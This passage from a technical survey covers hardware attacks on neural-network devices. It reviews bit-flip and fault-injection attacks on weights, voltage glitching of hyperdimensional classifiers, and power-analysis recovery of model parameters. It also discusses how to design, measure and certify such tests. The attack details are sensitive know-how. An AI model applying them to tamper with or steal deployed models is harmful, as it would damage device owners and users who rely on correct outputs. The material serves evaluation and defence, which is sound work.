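The evaluator can check the first row with a copy of the firmware, a debug adapter and an altered update file, whereas the cheaper of Gaine and colleagues' two fault injection set-ups cost about €30,000. An assessment that covers adversarial inputs and laser attacks but skips these checks could give a good score to a device whose model anyone with a cable can replace. This could happen even with certified secure boot on the chip, if the product's developer left the debug port open or kept the model outside the signed firmware.

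## Whether resistance to adversarial inputs carries over to hardware faults

Most of the few experiments on this question suggest that making a network more resistant to adversarial examples, most often through adversarial training, does not also protect it against faults in its weights. Several found that adversarially trained networks tolerated damaged weights less well than other networks. If this holds generally, a good score on an input-only test is not evidence that a network will tolerate hardware faults. The evidence is limited, however, because these experiments simulated faults in small networks and none flipped individual bits.

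### Why one kind of robustness might help the other

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) treats adversarial examples as faults in the input. Fault tolerance was one of the original reasons for using neural networks in safety-critical systems. But the paper concludes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults without tolerating input faults, so it doesn't claim that tolerance of one kind gives tolerance of the other.

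The bound that Tsai and colleagues derived for combined attacks shows more precisely what the two have in common. Suppose a network has four layers, and an attacker can change each input value by up to ε_x and each weight in the second layer by up to ε_w. The gap between the scores of classes i and j then shifts by at most

$$\Big[\varepsilon_w\|z\|_1+\varepsilon_x\|W^1\|_\infty\big(\|W^2\|_\infty+d\,\varepsilon_w\big)\Big]\times\|W^3\|_\infty\,\|W^4_i-W^4_j\|_1$$

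Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the first layer's outputs, ‖W‖∞ is the largest total weight (ignoring signs) entering any neuron in a layer, and d is the number of inputs to the second layer. The factors outside the brackets come from the later layers and amplify both kinds of error, so training that reduces these factors helps against both attacks, unless it narrows the gap between the scores just as much. Inside the brackets, the weight error grows with the first layer's outputs, while the input error grows with the weights of the first two layers.

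Another argument concerns the shape of the loss. At the end of training, a small weight change Δ raises the loss by about

$$L(W+\Delta)-L(W)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) uses the Hessian in training to make networks more resilient to corrupted parameters. If adversarial training also produced a flatter loss, it might protect the weights as a side effect. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, and many bit flips are large ones.

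Redundancy may also help. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) found that every attack it tested needed more bit flips when the network was twice as wide. This comparison is between networks with the same architecture, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result that ResNet-50 needed slightly fewer flips than the smaller ResNet-18.

The best evidence for a link comes from training with noisy weights. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, added random noise to an image classifier's weights during training to prepare it for an analog chip. Input attacks then succeeded less often, even when the network ran in ordinary software. Tsai and colleagues saw only a slight improvement in resistance to input attacks after training a network to withstand weight changes.

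### Why the two can come apart

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond very differently to the same fault. Suppose a ReLU neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight v. The output is v × max(0, wx), so w = 1 and v = 1 give the same output as w = 10 and v = 0.1. If the device stores w with a scale of 0.1 and v with a scale of 0.01, both versions fit exactly into 8-bit integers. The table shows the effect of flipping the top bit of v when x = 2.

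| Version | Output without a fault | v after the flip | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, v = 1 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| w = 10, v = 0.1 | 2 | −1.18 | −23.6 |

The same flip does ten times as much damage in the second version, although the first version is more sensitive to flips in w. Both versions have the same robust accuracy, so an input-only test can't detect the difference.

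Adversarial training also never exposes the network to a wrong weight, because it varies only the inputs. Training against weight changes would instead have to minimise the loss under the worst weight change Δ:

$$ \min_W\max_\Delta L(x;W+\Delta)$$

*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out that adversarial training doesn't carry over directly from inputs to weights, because the developer and the attacker would both be changing the weights. Tsai and colleagues call adversarial training on weights "not meaningful", which seems too strong, since *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reported some success with training on bit errors.

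An attacker who can change the weights can also remove the protection that adversarial training provides. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes a search for bits that, when flipped, lower the network's adversarial robustness but preserve its normal accuracy. The search computes two gradients for each bit, one for robustness and one for the loss, and uses their signs and the bit's current value to decide whether to flip it. A device that checks itself by classifying a few known images would probably still pass after this attack, although the robust accuracy measured in the laboratory would no longer apply.

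### Adversarially trained networks under faults

Tsai and colleagues attacked the inputs and weights of their digit-recognition networks together in 100 small steps. The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one. Adding a penalty based on their bound for weight errors improved its accuracy by about 24%, averaged over many combinations of limits on input and weight changes. This suggests that developers can train for both kinds of robustness, but only if the training objective includes both. It isn't clear that the penalty would also help against bit flips.

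*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) compares an adversarially trained network with one trained using Tikhonov regularization, which penalises large weights. The simulated faults set random parameters to zero. As the share of faulty parameters rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93% accuracy and the regularized one lost 1.14%. These figures cover only the damage beyond 50%, so a network that had already lost most of its accuracy by then would also show a small further loss. The comparison also doesn't show how a network trained with neither method would have done.

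Most of their other evidence is indirect. They used the gap between training and test accuracy as a measure of fault tolerance, reasoning that networks that fit their training data too closely also tolerate faults poorly. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.2 percentage points for the adversarially trained network, 9.3 for an ordinary network and 7.0 for the regularized one. But when adversarial training used an input perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, the gap was 8.2 points, less than the ordinary network's. On pictures of clothing, the gaps for the adversarially trained and ordinary networks differed by less than one point.

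The gap is also a poor substitute for a fault test, because an inaccurate network can have a small gap. A network that guessed at random would have none. Duddu and colleagues trained a network with heavy noise to protect the privacy of its training data. Its gap was only 0.75 points, but its test accuracy was 76%, compared with 90% for an ordinary network.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested faults on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They also set random weights to zero, and repeated each test five times. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the difference became clear above 20% faulty weights. At 40%, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on normal images had fallen from 98% to an average of 70%. The standard deviation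 was 31 percentage points, so accuracy must have varied widely depending on which weights failed.

Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from the training images, and that faults push it back. The adversarially trained network also received five more rounds of training than the ordinary one, which may also have contributed.

The faults in both studies also differ from the most damaging attacks on weights. Setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own size, while flipping the top bit of the weight 0.05 in the earlier example changes it by 1.28, about 25 times its size. The closest physical equivalent to zeroing weights is the electromagnetic pulse in the experiment by Breier and colleagues, which probably set many 8-bit weights close to zero. The two studies are therefore weak evidence about whether resistance to adversarial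 inputs protects against a few chosen bit flips.

### Hyperdimensional computing

Hyperdimensional computing is an alternative to neural networks that needs only simple operations on bits. It represents each input as a hypervector, a string of bits that is often several thousand bits long, and stores one hypervector for each class. To classify an input, the device counts how many bits differ between the input's hypervector and each stored one, and picks the class with the fewest differences. Because the information is spread over so many bits, hundreds of random errors rarely change the answer.

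In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sapui (2026) attacked FPGA implementations of this method and described a "robustness mismatch", in which tolerance of random errors hides serious weaknesses to physical attack.

Sapui first recovered the stored hypervectors from the chip's power consumption, using a neural network trained on power traces for which the correct bits were known. With 800,000 traces, the network recovered 93% of the bits of a digit classifier. On four other datasets, it recovered 88% to 91%. Measurements on another FPGA board with an ordinary oscilloscope gave 84% to 91%.

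In another attack, Sapui placed a small sensor circuit on the same FPGA as the classifier. The sensor detected dips in the shared supply voltage, so the attacker didn't need to attach a probe. The table shows how well copies made from the recovered bits worked.

| Dataset | Bits recovered | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83.3% | 81% | 78% |
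| Clothing | 79.8% | 79% | 73% |
| Spoken letters | 73.0% | 84% | 78% |

Here, error tolerance helps the thief. If a fraction e of the D bits in a copied hypervector is wrong at random, an input that differed from the original in h bits will differ from the copy in about

$$h'=(1-2e)\,h+eD$$

bits. Suppose D is 5,000, e is 0.167, and an input differs from the correct class in 1,500 bits and from another class in 2,000. The copy gives about 1,834 and 2,167, so the correct class still wins. The attack may be harder in practice than these results suggest, because Sapui selected the test inputs by comparing them with a reference version of the secret hypervector, which a real attacker might not have.

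Sapui also caused chosen misclassifications by glitching the voltage while the device compared hypervectors. The glitches turned a 4 into a 9 in 85% of cases, a normal heart recording into an abnormal one in 82%, and a cat into a dog in 75%. Success ranged from 72% to 85% across the 12 pairs of classes tested, though the dissertation's summary reports up to 89.7%. Doubling the hypervectors from 1,000 to 2,000 bits added redundancy but lowered success on digits by only about 3 percentage points.

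These rates apply to inputs that Sapui selected because their two highest class scores were nearly equal. The gap between the scores had to be at least 1.5 standard deviations below average, a cut-off that about 7% of inputs would meet if the gaps were normally distributed. The target classes were also similar to the correct ones, so the results don't show that an attacker could make the network assign any input to any class. Inputs near a decision boundary are also easy targets for adversarial examples, so an evaluator could use this gap to choose inputs for both hardware-fault and adversarial tests.

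Masking the hypervectors with random bits and shuffling their order reduced successful glitches to 2% or 3%. It also lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and made the device 11% to 15% slower. The results for masking against power measurements are harder to interpret. Sapui reports that bit recovery fell from 93% to 18%, close to random guessing. But random guessing should get half the bits right, and an attacker who was right only 18% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 82% of the time. The 18% may therefore measure something other than the share of correct bits.

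### Noise in analog hardware

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the resulting currents add up to the weighted sum of the inputs, so it doesn't have to move the weights to a processor. The conductances are never exact and fluctuate over time, which adds noise to every calculation.

Lammie and colleagues tested whether this noise protects against adversarial examples, using a CIFAR-10 classifier on a chip with phase-change memory. They ran three attacks, two of which don't use gradients and so aren't affected by gradient noise. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. All three attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on digital hardware or in software, but the noise also lowered the chip's accuracy from about 88.4% to 84.3%.

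This comparison favours the chip, because the researchers designed the attacks against it on a simulation but designed those against the other platforms on the platforms themselves. Attacks that assumed full access to the chip were also less effective. To use gradients, an attacker with this access has to estimate the actual weights by measuring each layer's inputs and outputs. The estimate is also a stolen copy of the model, so an evaluator should count it as a loss of secrecy even if the adversarial examples fail.

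Lammie and colleagues left physical attacks out of their study, so their results don't show that the chip resists them. The noise in their model is random and centred on zero, whereas an attacker can cause a large error in one direction. Random noise also offers limited protection against side-channel analysis, because an attacker can reduce the noise tenfold by averaging 100 measurements.

Some of the variation may help the attacker. In Sapui's simulations of analog in-memory hardware, differences between memory devices and random jumps in their conductance produced data-dependent signals that were enough to recover the weights. In Sapui's tests on real magnetic memory, which keeps its contents without power, voltage glitches during writing left permanent wrong bits, although the stored data were encryption keys rather than weights.

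*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most studies of faults in such hardware measure whether the network still works correctly, not whether a change in the hardware makes it easier to extract information.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization can increase or reduce the effect of a small input change. If a device rounds an intermediate value to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.110 to 0.112 disappears, but a change from 0.149 to 0.151 becomes a change from 0.1 to 0.2, which is 50 times larger. In the tests by Lammie and colleagues, input attacks succeeded less often on digital hardware with 4-bit weights than on the same network in floating point.

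Relative to the largest weight, the worst bit flip is slightly bigger in a 4-bit network than in an 8-bit one. In a signed 8-bit format with a largest weight of 127 steps, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps. In a 4-bit format, the largest weight is 7 steps and the flip moves it by 8. A 4-bit network could therefore resist adversarial examples better than an 8-bit one without being any safer against bit flips chosen by an attacker.

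*T-BFA* (2020) describes bit-flip attacks that force a network to give chosen wrong answers. Against a network whose weights were all −1 or 1, the attacks needed about five times as many flips but still succeeded more than 97% of the time, with a few dozen flips at most.

Pruning, the removal of a network's least useful weights, has a disputed effect on adversarial robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel cite one study in which heavy pruning preserved accuracy on normal inputs but substantially reduced robustness, and two in which pruning improved robustness. The studies differed in whether they removed single weights or whole filters, and in how they trained the networks.

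Dangarikar and Merkel removed up to 80% of the weights of the adversarially trained digit network, retrained it, and then set some of the remaining weights to zero. The table shows average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs. "Attacked" means under a strong white-box input attack.

| Weights removed | Normal images, no faults | Attacked images, no faults | Normal images, 40% faults | Attacked images, 40% faults |
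|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Pruning made little difference when there were no faults. Moderately pruned networks did best on average under faults, but the results varied so much that Dangarikar and Merkel conclude only that pruning didn't clearly increase sensitivity to faults.

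That conclusion depends on counting faults as a share of the remaining weights. If pruning reduces a layer from 1,000 weights to 200, then 80 faults would damage 8% of the weights before pruning but 40% afterwards. The pruned network may therefore be the easier target for an attacker who can cause only a fixed number of faults, even if both networks are equally robust to adversarial examples.

The way the device stores a pruned network also affects what a fault can do. If it keeps the removed weights as zeros, a fault can make them nonzero again. The laser described earlier can only turn a 0 into a 1, so it can flip any bit of a zero byte. If the device stores only the remaining weights, it must also record their positions, often as the distance from one weight to the next. Distances of 3, 2 and 4 stand for positions 3, 5 and 9. If one bit flip turns the 3 into a 7, the positions become 7,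 9 and 13, and the device multiplies all three weights by the wrong inputs. A test that only sets remaining weights to zero doesn't cover either kind of fault.

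## How physical tests are designed and measured

A good score against adversarial inputs is weak evidence of resistance to hardware faults, so an evaluator has to inject faults and measure their effects. The results depend on the network, where the probe is, when it fires and how many attempts the evaluator makes, so two careful teams can get very different results for the same device.

### The stages of a test campaign

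The evaluator first chooses the asset, which is what the device must protect, because this determines which faults count as successful attacks. If the asset is the decision of a face recognition lock, a fault succeeds when the lock opens for a stranger. If the asset is the secrecy of the model, even a slight change in the output may count as a success, because it can reveal part of a weight.

The next step is to use a very simple program to find out exactly what a fault does. Dumont and colleagues began their laser tests with a single neuron that had four weights. They moved the laser along the memory and read the weight before and after each pulse. This confirmed the fault model and showed which bit each laser position affected. In a complete network, they would have seen only a wrong answer, which many different faults could have caused.

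Evaluators can save time by using access that an attacker wouldn't have. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* used a board that allowed inspection of the processor's state after a fault, although the final attack didn't need this. Evaluators who do the same should report separately what access the attack itself requires.

Simulation can then rank the targets, as Dumont and colleagues did to choose 20 weights to attack with a laser. On a closed chip, the evaluator has to search for good settings on the device itself. For the Neural Compute Stick 2, Kučerák and colleagues calculated that even a coarse grid of positions, heights and voltages would contain more than a million combinations. They used an optimization program to choose the settings based on the change in accuracy.

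A search like this keeps returning to settings that cause faults, so the share of attempts that cause faults during the search can't be used to estimate a success rate. Kučerák and colleagues therefore fixed the settings after the search and measured the rates in new trials. Before each trial, they reloaded the model so that damage couldn't carry over, and checked it with a known image.

They also measured accuracy without pulses at the start of each day, using the same 512 images as in the trials. They cooled the device with a fan because heat had slowed its clock and changed the fault rates in early tests. The software that triggered the pulse had a delay of some milliseconds, which made the timing too imprecise to target a particular layer. Their results therefore can't show which layers are most vulnerable.

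### Classifying the outcomes

An evaluator usually sorts each fault-injection attempt into one of four classes: the fault has no effect, the device crashes, the device detects the fault, or the device gives a wrong result without warning. The last is usually the most dangerous, though a crash can also be serious if the device controls a machine.

The result depends on where the boundaries between outcome classes are set. Kučerák and colleagues counted a trial as unchanged if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal, which is about five of the 512 images. This is reasonable for measuring general damage, but a fault that made the device misread only one particular image would also count as unchanged, even if that was the attacker's goal.

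Device failures can make other outcomes look rarer than they are. VGG-11's accuracy collapsed in 19% of trials when the pulse came during inference and in 29% when it came before. But the device failed in 40% of the trials with a pulse during inference and only 12% of those with a pulse before it. Among the trials that finished, the collapse rates were almost the same, at 31% and 33%. Kučerák and colleagues recommend reporting the rates of wrong answers, lasting damage and device failures together.

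The evaluator also needs to know how long a fault lasts, which they can test by classifying the same image again after the pulse. If the second result is correct, the fault probably affected only a temporary value, but if it is still wrong, the fault may have changed the stored model. Kučerák and colleagues saw both patterns among the trials with small changes in accuracy.

### How a metric can mislead

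Research on bit-flip attacks has often measured robustness by the number of flips needed to reduce a network to random guessing. Hector and colleagues showed in 2022 why this is a poor measure. They trained two image classifiers five times each on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. They attacked each trained network five times, using a different set of 256 images each time to search for bits to flip. The table shows the average number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to each of four levels, with the lowest and highest averages among the five trainings in brackets.

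| Accuracy reached | VGG-11 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.4 (3.0 to 4.0) | 2.8 (1.6 to 3.6) |
| 50% | 7.6 (6.6 to 9.0) | 5.0 (2.4 to 6.6) |
| 25% | 15.4 (13.2 to 19.6) | 8.5 (3.6 to 12.4) |
| 11%, close to guessing | 73.0 (42.6 to 113.2) | 19.0 (7.0 to 27.4) |

VGG-11 needed about 15 bit flips to fall to 25% accuracy and another 58 to fall to 11%, so most of the roughly 73 flips came after the network was already useless. If the evaluator reports only the flips needed to reach 11%, VGG-11 looks almost four times as robust as ResNet-20. But to fall to 75% accuracy, where the damage may first matter to a user, VGG-11 needs only about 1.2 times as many flips as ResNet-20.

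The number of flips needed to reach 11% also varies greatly by chance. The five VGG-11 networks differed only in their random starting weights, but one needed 43 flips on average and another 113. A developer who trained one network with a new defence and one without could see a difference this large even if the defence did nothing.

The number of flips also depends on the images used for the search. For the VGG-11 network that needed 113 flips on average, the standard deviation across the five attacks was 52, so the average has a standard error of about 23. Hector and colleagues also found that an earlier paper had reported averages of 57 and 16 flips in two experiments on the same VGG-11 model.

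They therefore advise evaluators either to fix a budget, such as 20 bit flips, and report the accuracy that remains, or to report the number of flips needed to reach several levels of accuracy. A fixed budget is useful if the evaluator knows how many faults an attacker can cause. Otherwise, the full curve of accuracy against flips is more informative, because readers can look up the accuracy for any budget.

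The evaluator should repeat the test with several training runs and several sets of images, and state how the networks were trained. In a network with only fully connected layers, changing the learning rate shifted by about 45 the number of bit flips needed to reduce accuracy to random guessing. If a defence raises the number of flips by no more than this kind of variation, the test is weak evidence that the defence works.

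But repeating a poor attack doesn't help. In the earlier example, a search restricted to the first layer needed over 50 fewer flips than the standard search, so an evaluator who ran only the standard search would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. Hector and colleagues recommend running both kinds of search. The evaluator should then base the robustness claim on whichever attack needs the fewest flips.

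### Where simulation and hardware disagree

Simulation costs little and can't damage the device, but it includes only the faults the evaluator has thought of. For example, flipping weight bits in software can't reproduce a fault that sends the processor to the wrong part of its program. More detailed simulators also model the processor, but they tend to be slow and test only one program input at a time, according to *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025).

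Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino compared hardware and software fault tests on 14 image classifiers in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (2025). They ran the networks on an AMD accelerator built from the configurable circuits of an FPGA. For each network, they flipped 5,000 bits, one at a time, in the configuration that defines those circuits. In separate software tests, they changed single bits in the weights or activations. After each fault, they classified 500 images and compared the answers with those of the undamaged network.

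| Effect of one fault | Circuit configuration, on the device | Weight, in software | Activation, in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only the confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of answers changed | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of answers changed | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Device stopped | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests tend to underestimate the impact of faults. This is true if we count only faults with a visible effect. On the device, 98% of these changed an answer or stopped the accelerator, compared with 50% in software tests on weights and 25% in software tests on activations. But the software tests overestimated the impact if we count every fault, since only 14% of all faults on the device changed an answer or stopped the accelerator, compared with 50% for weights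 and 19% for activations.

The results disagree mainly because the tests damaged different things. Many configuration bits don't control an active part of the circuit, so flipping them has no effect. Flipping one that does can damage a circuit that the accelerator uses for many calculations, whatever network it is running. This may be why the results on the device were similar for all 14 networks, while those in software varied widely.

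The software tests also used 32-bit floating-point networks, while the accelerator used 8-bit integers. Flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can make the weight enormous, as in the earlier examples. Flipping a low-order bit can cause a tiny change in confidence that 8-bit rounding would remove. The software tests also ran without an accelerator, so they could not show faults that make one stop working.

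The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a software test predicts faults in the weights of a real device. Buccellato and colleagues leave that question to future work and say software tests may still be a good approximation for such faults. In their tests on the device, they altered the configuration file before loading it, so the tests didn't involve a physical disturbance. The device tests took about 10.5 seconds per fault, compared with 2.8 seconds in software.

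In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating the robustness of neural networks*, Alkema (2024) tried to match individual faults to a simulation. Alkema used irregular clock pulses to disturb a small digit classifier on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, and counted a glitch as successful if it changed any of the network's ten output scores. Most successful glitches didn't change the predicted digit, and most could be repeated only 5% to 10% of the time with the same settings.

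Alkema then used a debugger to skip the instructions that the glitches seemed to have hit. None of these simulated skips reproduced the output of a real glitch. The fault model may have been wrong, since a glitch might leave an instruction half finished instead of skipping it. Alkema may also have skipped the wrong instructions. It was hard to tell which ones the glitches hit, because the equipment added a small delay before each glitch, the processor's timing varied by a few clock cycles, and the debugger couldn't run during a real glitch.

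One recorded fault looks different from a simple skip. The glitch raised the score for the digit 5 from 3.18 to 131,075.19, an increase of almost exactly 2¹⁷, and left the other nine scores unchanged. Alkema was aiming at the hidden layer, where a wrong value would normally change all ten scores. A corrupted number in the output layer is therefore a more likely cause than a skipped step in the hidden layer.

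Simulation and hardware results can agree closely if the evaluator measures the fault model first, as in the laser experiments. An evaluator can check the agreement by injecting a sample of the simulated faults on the real device. The sample should include some targets that ranked as harmless in simulation, because testing only the top-ranked ones can't reveal a weakness that didn't show up there.

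### What a series of failed attempts proves

Suppose an evaluator fires 1,000 pulses and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each pulse succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

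For 1,000 attempts, p is about 0.3%. Even a rate this low can be enough for an attacker who owns the device and can keep trying. The attack on Android's secure boot described earlier made about 180 attempts every 15 minutes. At that pace, a 0.3% success rate would give the attacker one success roughly every 28 minutes.

To lower the bound on the success rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million attempts without a success. At 10.5 seconds each, the time per fault on the AMD accelerator, this would take about a year on one board.

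The bound also applies only to the settings that the evaluator tried. Suppose one in 1,000 pulses at random positions above a chip makes the network's accuracy collapse. An evaluator who fired 1,000 of these pulses would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no collapse, and could then correctly report a rate below 0.3% for random positions. The rate at the chip's weakest position could still be far higher. At the position that Kučerák and colleagues found by searching, 18% to 29% of pulses fired before inference caused a collapse, depending on the network. More pulses at random positions would make the evaluator's figure more precise without revealing a weak spot like this.

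Success rates also need an error range. ResNet-18 collapsed in 47 of 256 trials (18%) when the pulse came before inference, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 24%. This interval applies to one device at one position, so it doesn't cover differences between chips of the same model.

### The t-test for leakage

For side channels, evaluators often start with a statistical test that looks for any link between the device's power use and its data. They record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. For each moment in the trace, they then calculate

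$$t=\frac{\bar x-\bar y}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_x^2}{n}+\dfrac{s_y^2}{n}}}$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the average measurements of the two groups, s² is the variance within each group, and n is the number of traces in each. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the evaluator concludes that the device leaks. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, give the chance of a false alarm at any one moment as about 6.8 in a million. TVLA, or Test Vector Leakage Assessment, is the name of this procedure.

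However, false alarms become more likely as a trace gets longer. Mikulec and colleagues analysed 108,300 moments in each trace, so the usual threshold of 4.5 would produce an average of 0.74 false alarms on a device with no leakage. *Rosita++* (2021) warns that this threshold is too low for long traces. Raising it to about 5 would limit the chance of any false alarm in a trace of this length to 5%, but would also make small leaks harder to find.

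*Rosita* (2019), on protecting ciphers from power analysis, notes that finding a leak with the test reveals little about whether an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator still has to try an attack to find out.

A pass is even harder to interpret. A moment with no leakage would stay within the threshold about 99.999% of the time, but that isn't the probability that a device which passes has no leakage. *POLARIS* (2025) misreads the figure when it describes a cipher that stays within the threshold as protected with 99.999% confidence.

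A device with a small leak can pass the test because the evaluator collected too few traces. When the groups really differ, the average t grows with the square root of the number of traces per group. If the average t is 2 with 5,000 traces per group, it takes about 25,000 per group to reach the threshold of 4.5. Even then, random variation would keep t below the threshold in about half of tests.

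*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) used groups of 5,000 runs to test whether the running time of activation functions depended on the input. The unprotected functions failed the test, but with the countermeasure the t-statistic stayed below the threshold of 4.5. This is evidence that the countermeasure reduced the timing leak, but the test didn't measure power use and can't rule out a smaller timing leak.

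The t-test can also miss leaks that don't change the average. Mikulec and colleagues examined one neuron of a digit classifier on a Cortex-M4. The program randomly reordered the neuron's 784 multiplications for each run. In one of the settings they tested, with 25,000 traces in each group, t stayed below the threshold of 4.5 throughout the trace. They then applied the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of measurements instead of just the averages. With its threshold set to give the same rate of false alarms, it flagged three points in the trace.

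Three alarms are only slightly more than chance might produce, so the researchers checked whether an attacker could use them. They combined the measurements at two moments that the Anderson–Darling test had selected and ran a correlation attack with 50,000 traces. The correct exponent of the neuron's first weight ranked first, but it ranked lower when they instead used the two moments with the strongest t-test results.

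The researchers recovered the weight's exponent, but not its sign or exact value. They assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5, which left 14 possible exponents. The correct one puts the weight's magnitude between 0.0625 and 0.125. One of the two moments came at the end of the calculation, when the sum includes all 784 products whatever their order, so shuffling may not hide this leak.

This test can't detect leaks of some secrets. If the two groups of traces come from the same network, both contain the same sequence of layers and neurons, so the test finds no difference in that sequence, even if an attacker could count the layers from a single trace.

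A well-known case from cryptography shows that a program can pass a leakage test and still be vulnerable to a real attack. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, describes an AES program with masking and shuffling for which a preliminary test found no leakage in 100,000 measurements. In 2020, Bronchain and Standaert needed fewer than 2,000 measurements to narrow the 128-bit key down to about four billion candidates, few enough for a computer to try one by one. They knew the program's source code and, while preparing the attack, the random numbers it used for protection. This let them attack each protection separately and combine many small leaks.

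Azouaoui and colleagues recommend starting an evaluation with this kind of well-informed attacker, then removing one advantage at a time and measuring how much harder the attack becomes. For a neural network, that would mean trying to recover the weights with full knowledge of the program and its random numbers, then trying again without that knowledge. If even the best-informed attempt fails, that is stronger evidence that the model is safe than a t-test value below 4.5, although a better attack might still succeed.

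## What security certification and AI rules examine today

An edge device may have to meet two separate sets of security rules. Security certification for chips and connected devices includes tests for fault injection and side-channel leakage, mainly to protect cryptographic keys and startup code. AI laws and standards cover adversarial examples, poisoned training data and stolen models, but contain little about physical attacks. A device can therefore satisfy both even if nobody has tested whether a voltage glitch changes the neural network's outputs or whether the chip's emissions reveal the network's weights.

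### Certification that tests the hardware

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes a security target, which lists what the product must protect (its assets), the threats to those assets and the product's defences. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The EU runs its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on how thoroughly the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities, on a scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, where the top three steps count as "high".

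At any AVA_VAN level, the laboratory can leave out physical attacks if the security target assumes that no attacker can get hold of the product. Smartcard makers usually aim for AVA_VAN.5, and they can't sensibly make that assumption because a card's owner may be the attacker. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides guidance for smartcard evaluations in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It describes attacks such as opening the chip, defeating its sensors, disturbing it with faults and measuring its emissions, and explains how to score the effort each one takes. If the developer and the laboratory disagree about a score, the certification body decides.

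ENISA estimates that testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months, and that testing a product built on an already certified chip takes one to three. The European Commission had adopted an earlier version of the guidance in January 2024, but it had not yet adopted the 2025 version when ENISA published it, so the 2025 version was not binding.

Common Criteria lets the author of the security target choose which assets to list. A developer could include a neural network's weights and its outputs, which the device would have to protect against unauthorised changes. But a developer can also list only the keys and the start-up code. A glitch that makes the network produce a wrong output for an image would then not count against the product, and a buyer would have to read the security target to notice.

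The smartcard guidance also treats secrets in a way that suits cryptographic keys better than neural network weights. If a laboratory recovers only some bits of a key or PIN, it has to work out how an attacker would obtain the rest, for example by trying all remaining combinations. An attacker who steals a neural network may not need the exact weights, because an approximate copy can be good enough for making adversarial examples. A laboratory that counted only exact recovery as a successful attack would therefore underestimate the risk.

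Arm and several test laboratories founded PSA Certified, a certification scheme for connected devices. Its evaluations have a fixed length, so makers of cheap chips can predict the cost more easily. Level 1 is a questionnaire, and Levels 2 to 4 involve laboratory tests. Level 2 concentrates on software attacks, and testing against physical attacks starts mainly at Level 3.

The attacks listed in PSA Certified's *Attack Methods* (2024) overlap heavily with the attacks on neural networks described so far. They include glitches during start-up, glitches that unlock the debug port, Rowhammer, copying the flash memory and probing external DRAM. The document also covers side-channel and fault attacks on ciphers. A laboratory that can carry out these tests already has much of the equipment needed to attack a neural network.

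However, the scheme evaluates only the root of trust, the hardware and firmware on which the device's other security functions depend. The root of trust includes the start-up code, the device's secret keys and the code that checks updates. PSA Certified explicitly excludes the application, which normally includes the neural network. Moving the network into the chip's secure area would not necessarily bring it into the evaluation, because application-specific services can run there while remaining outside the evaluated root of trust.

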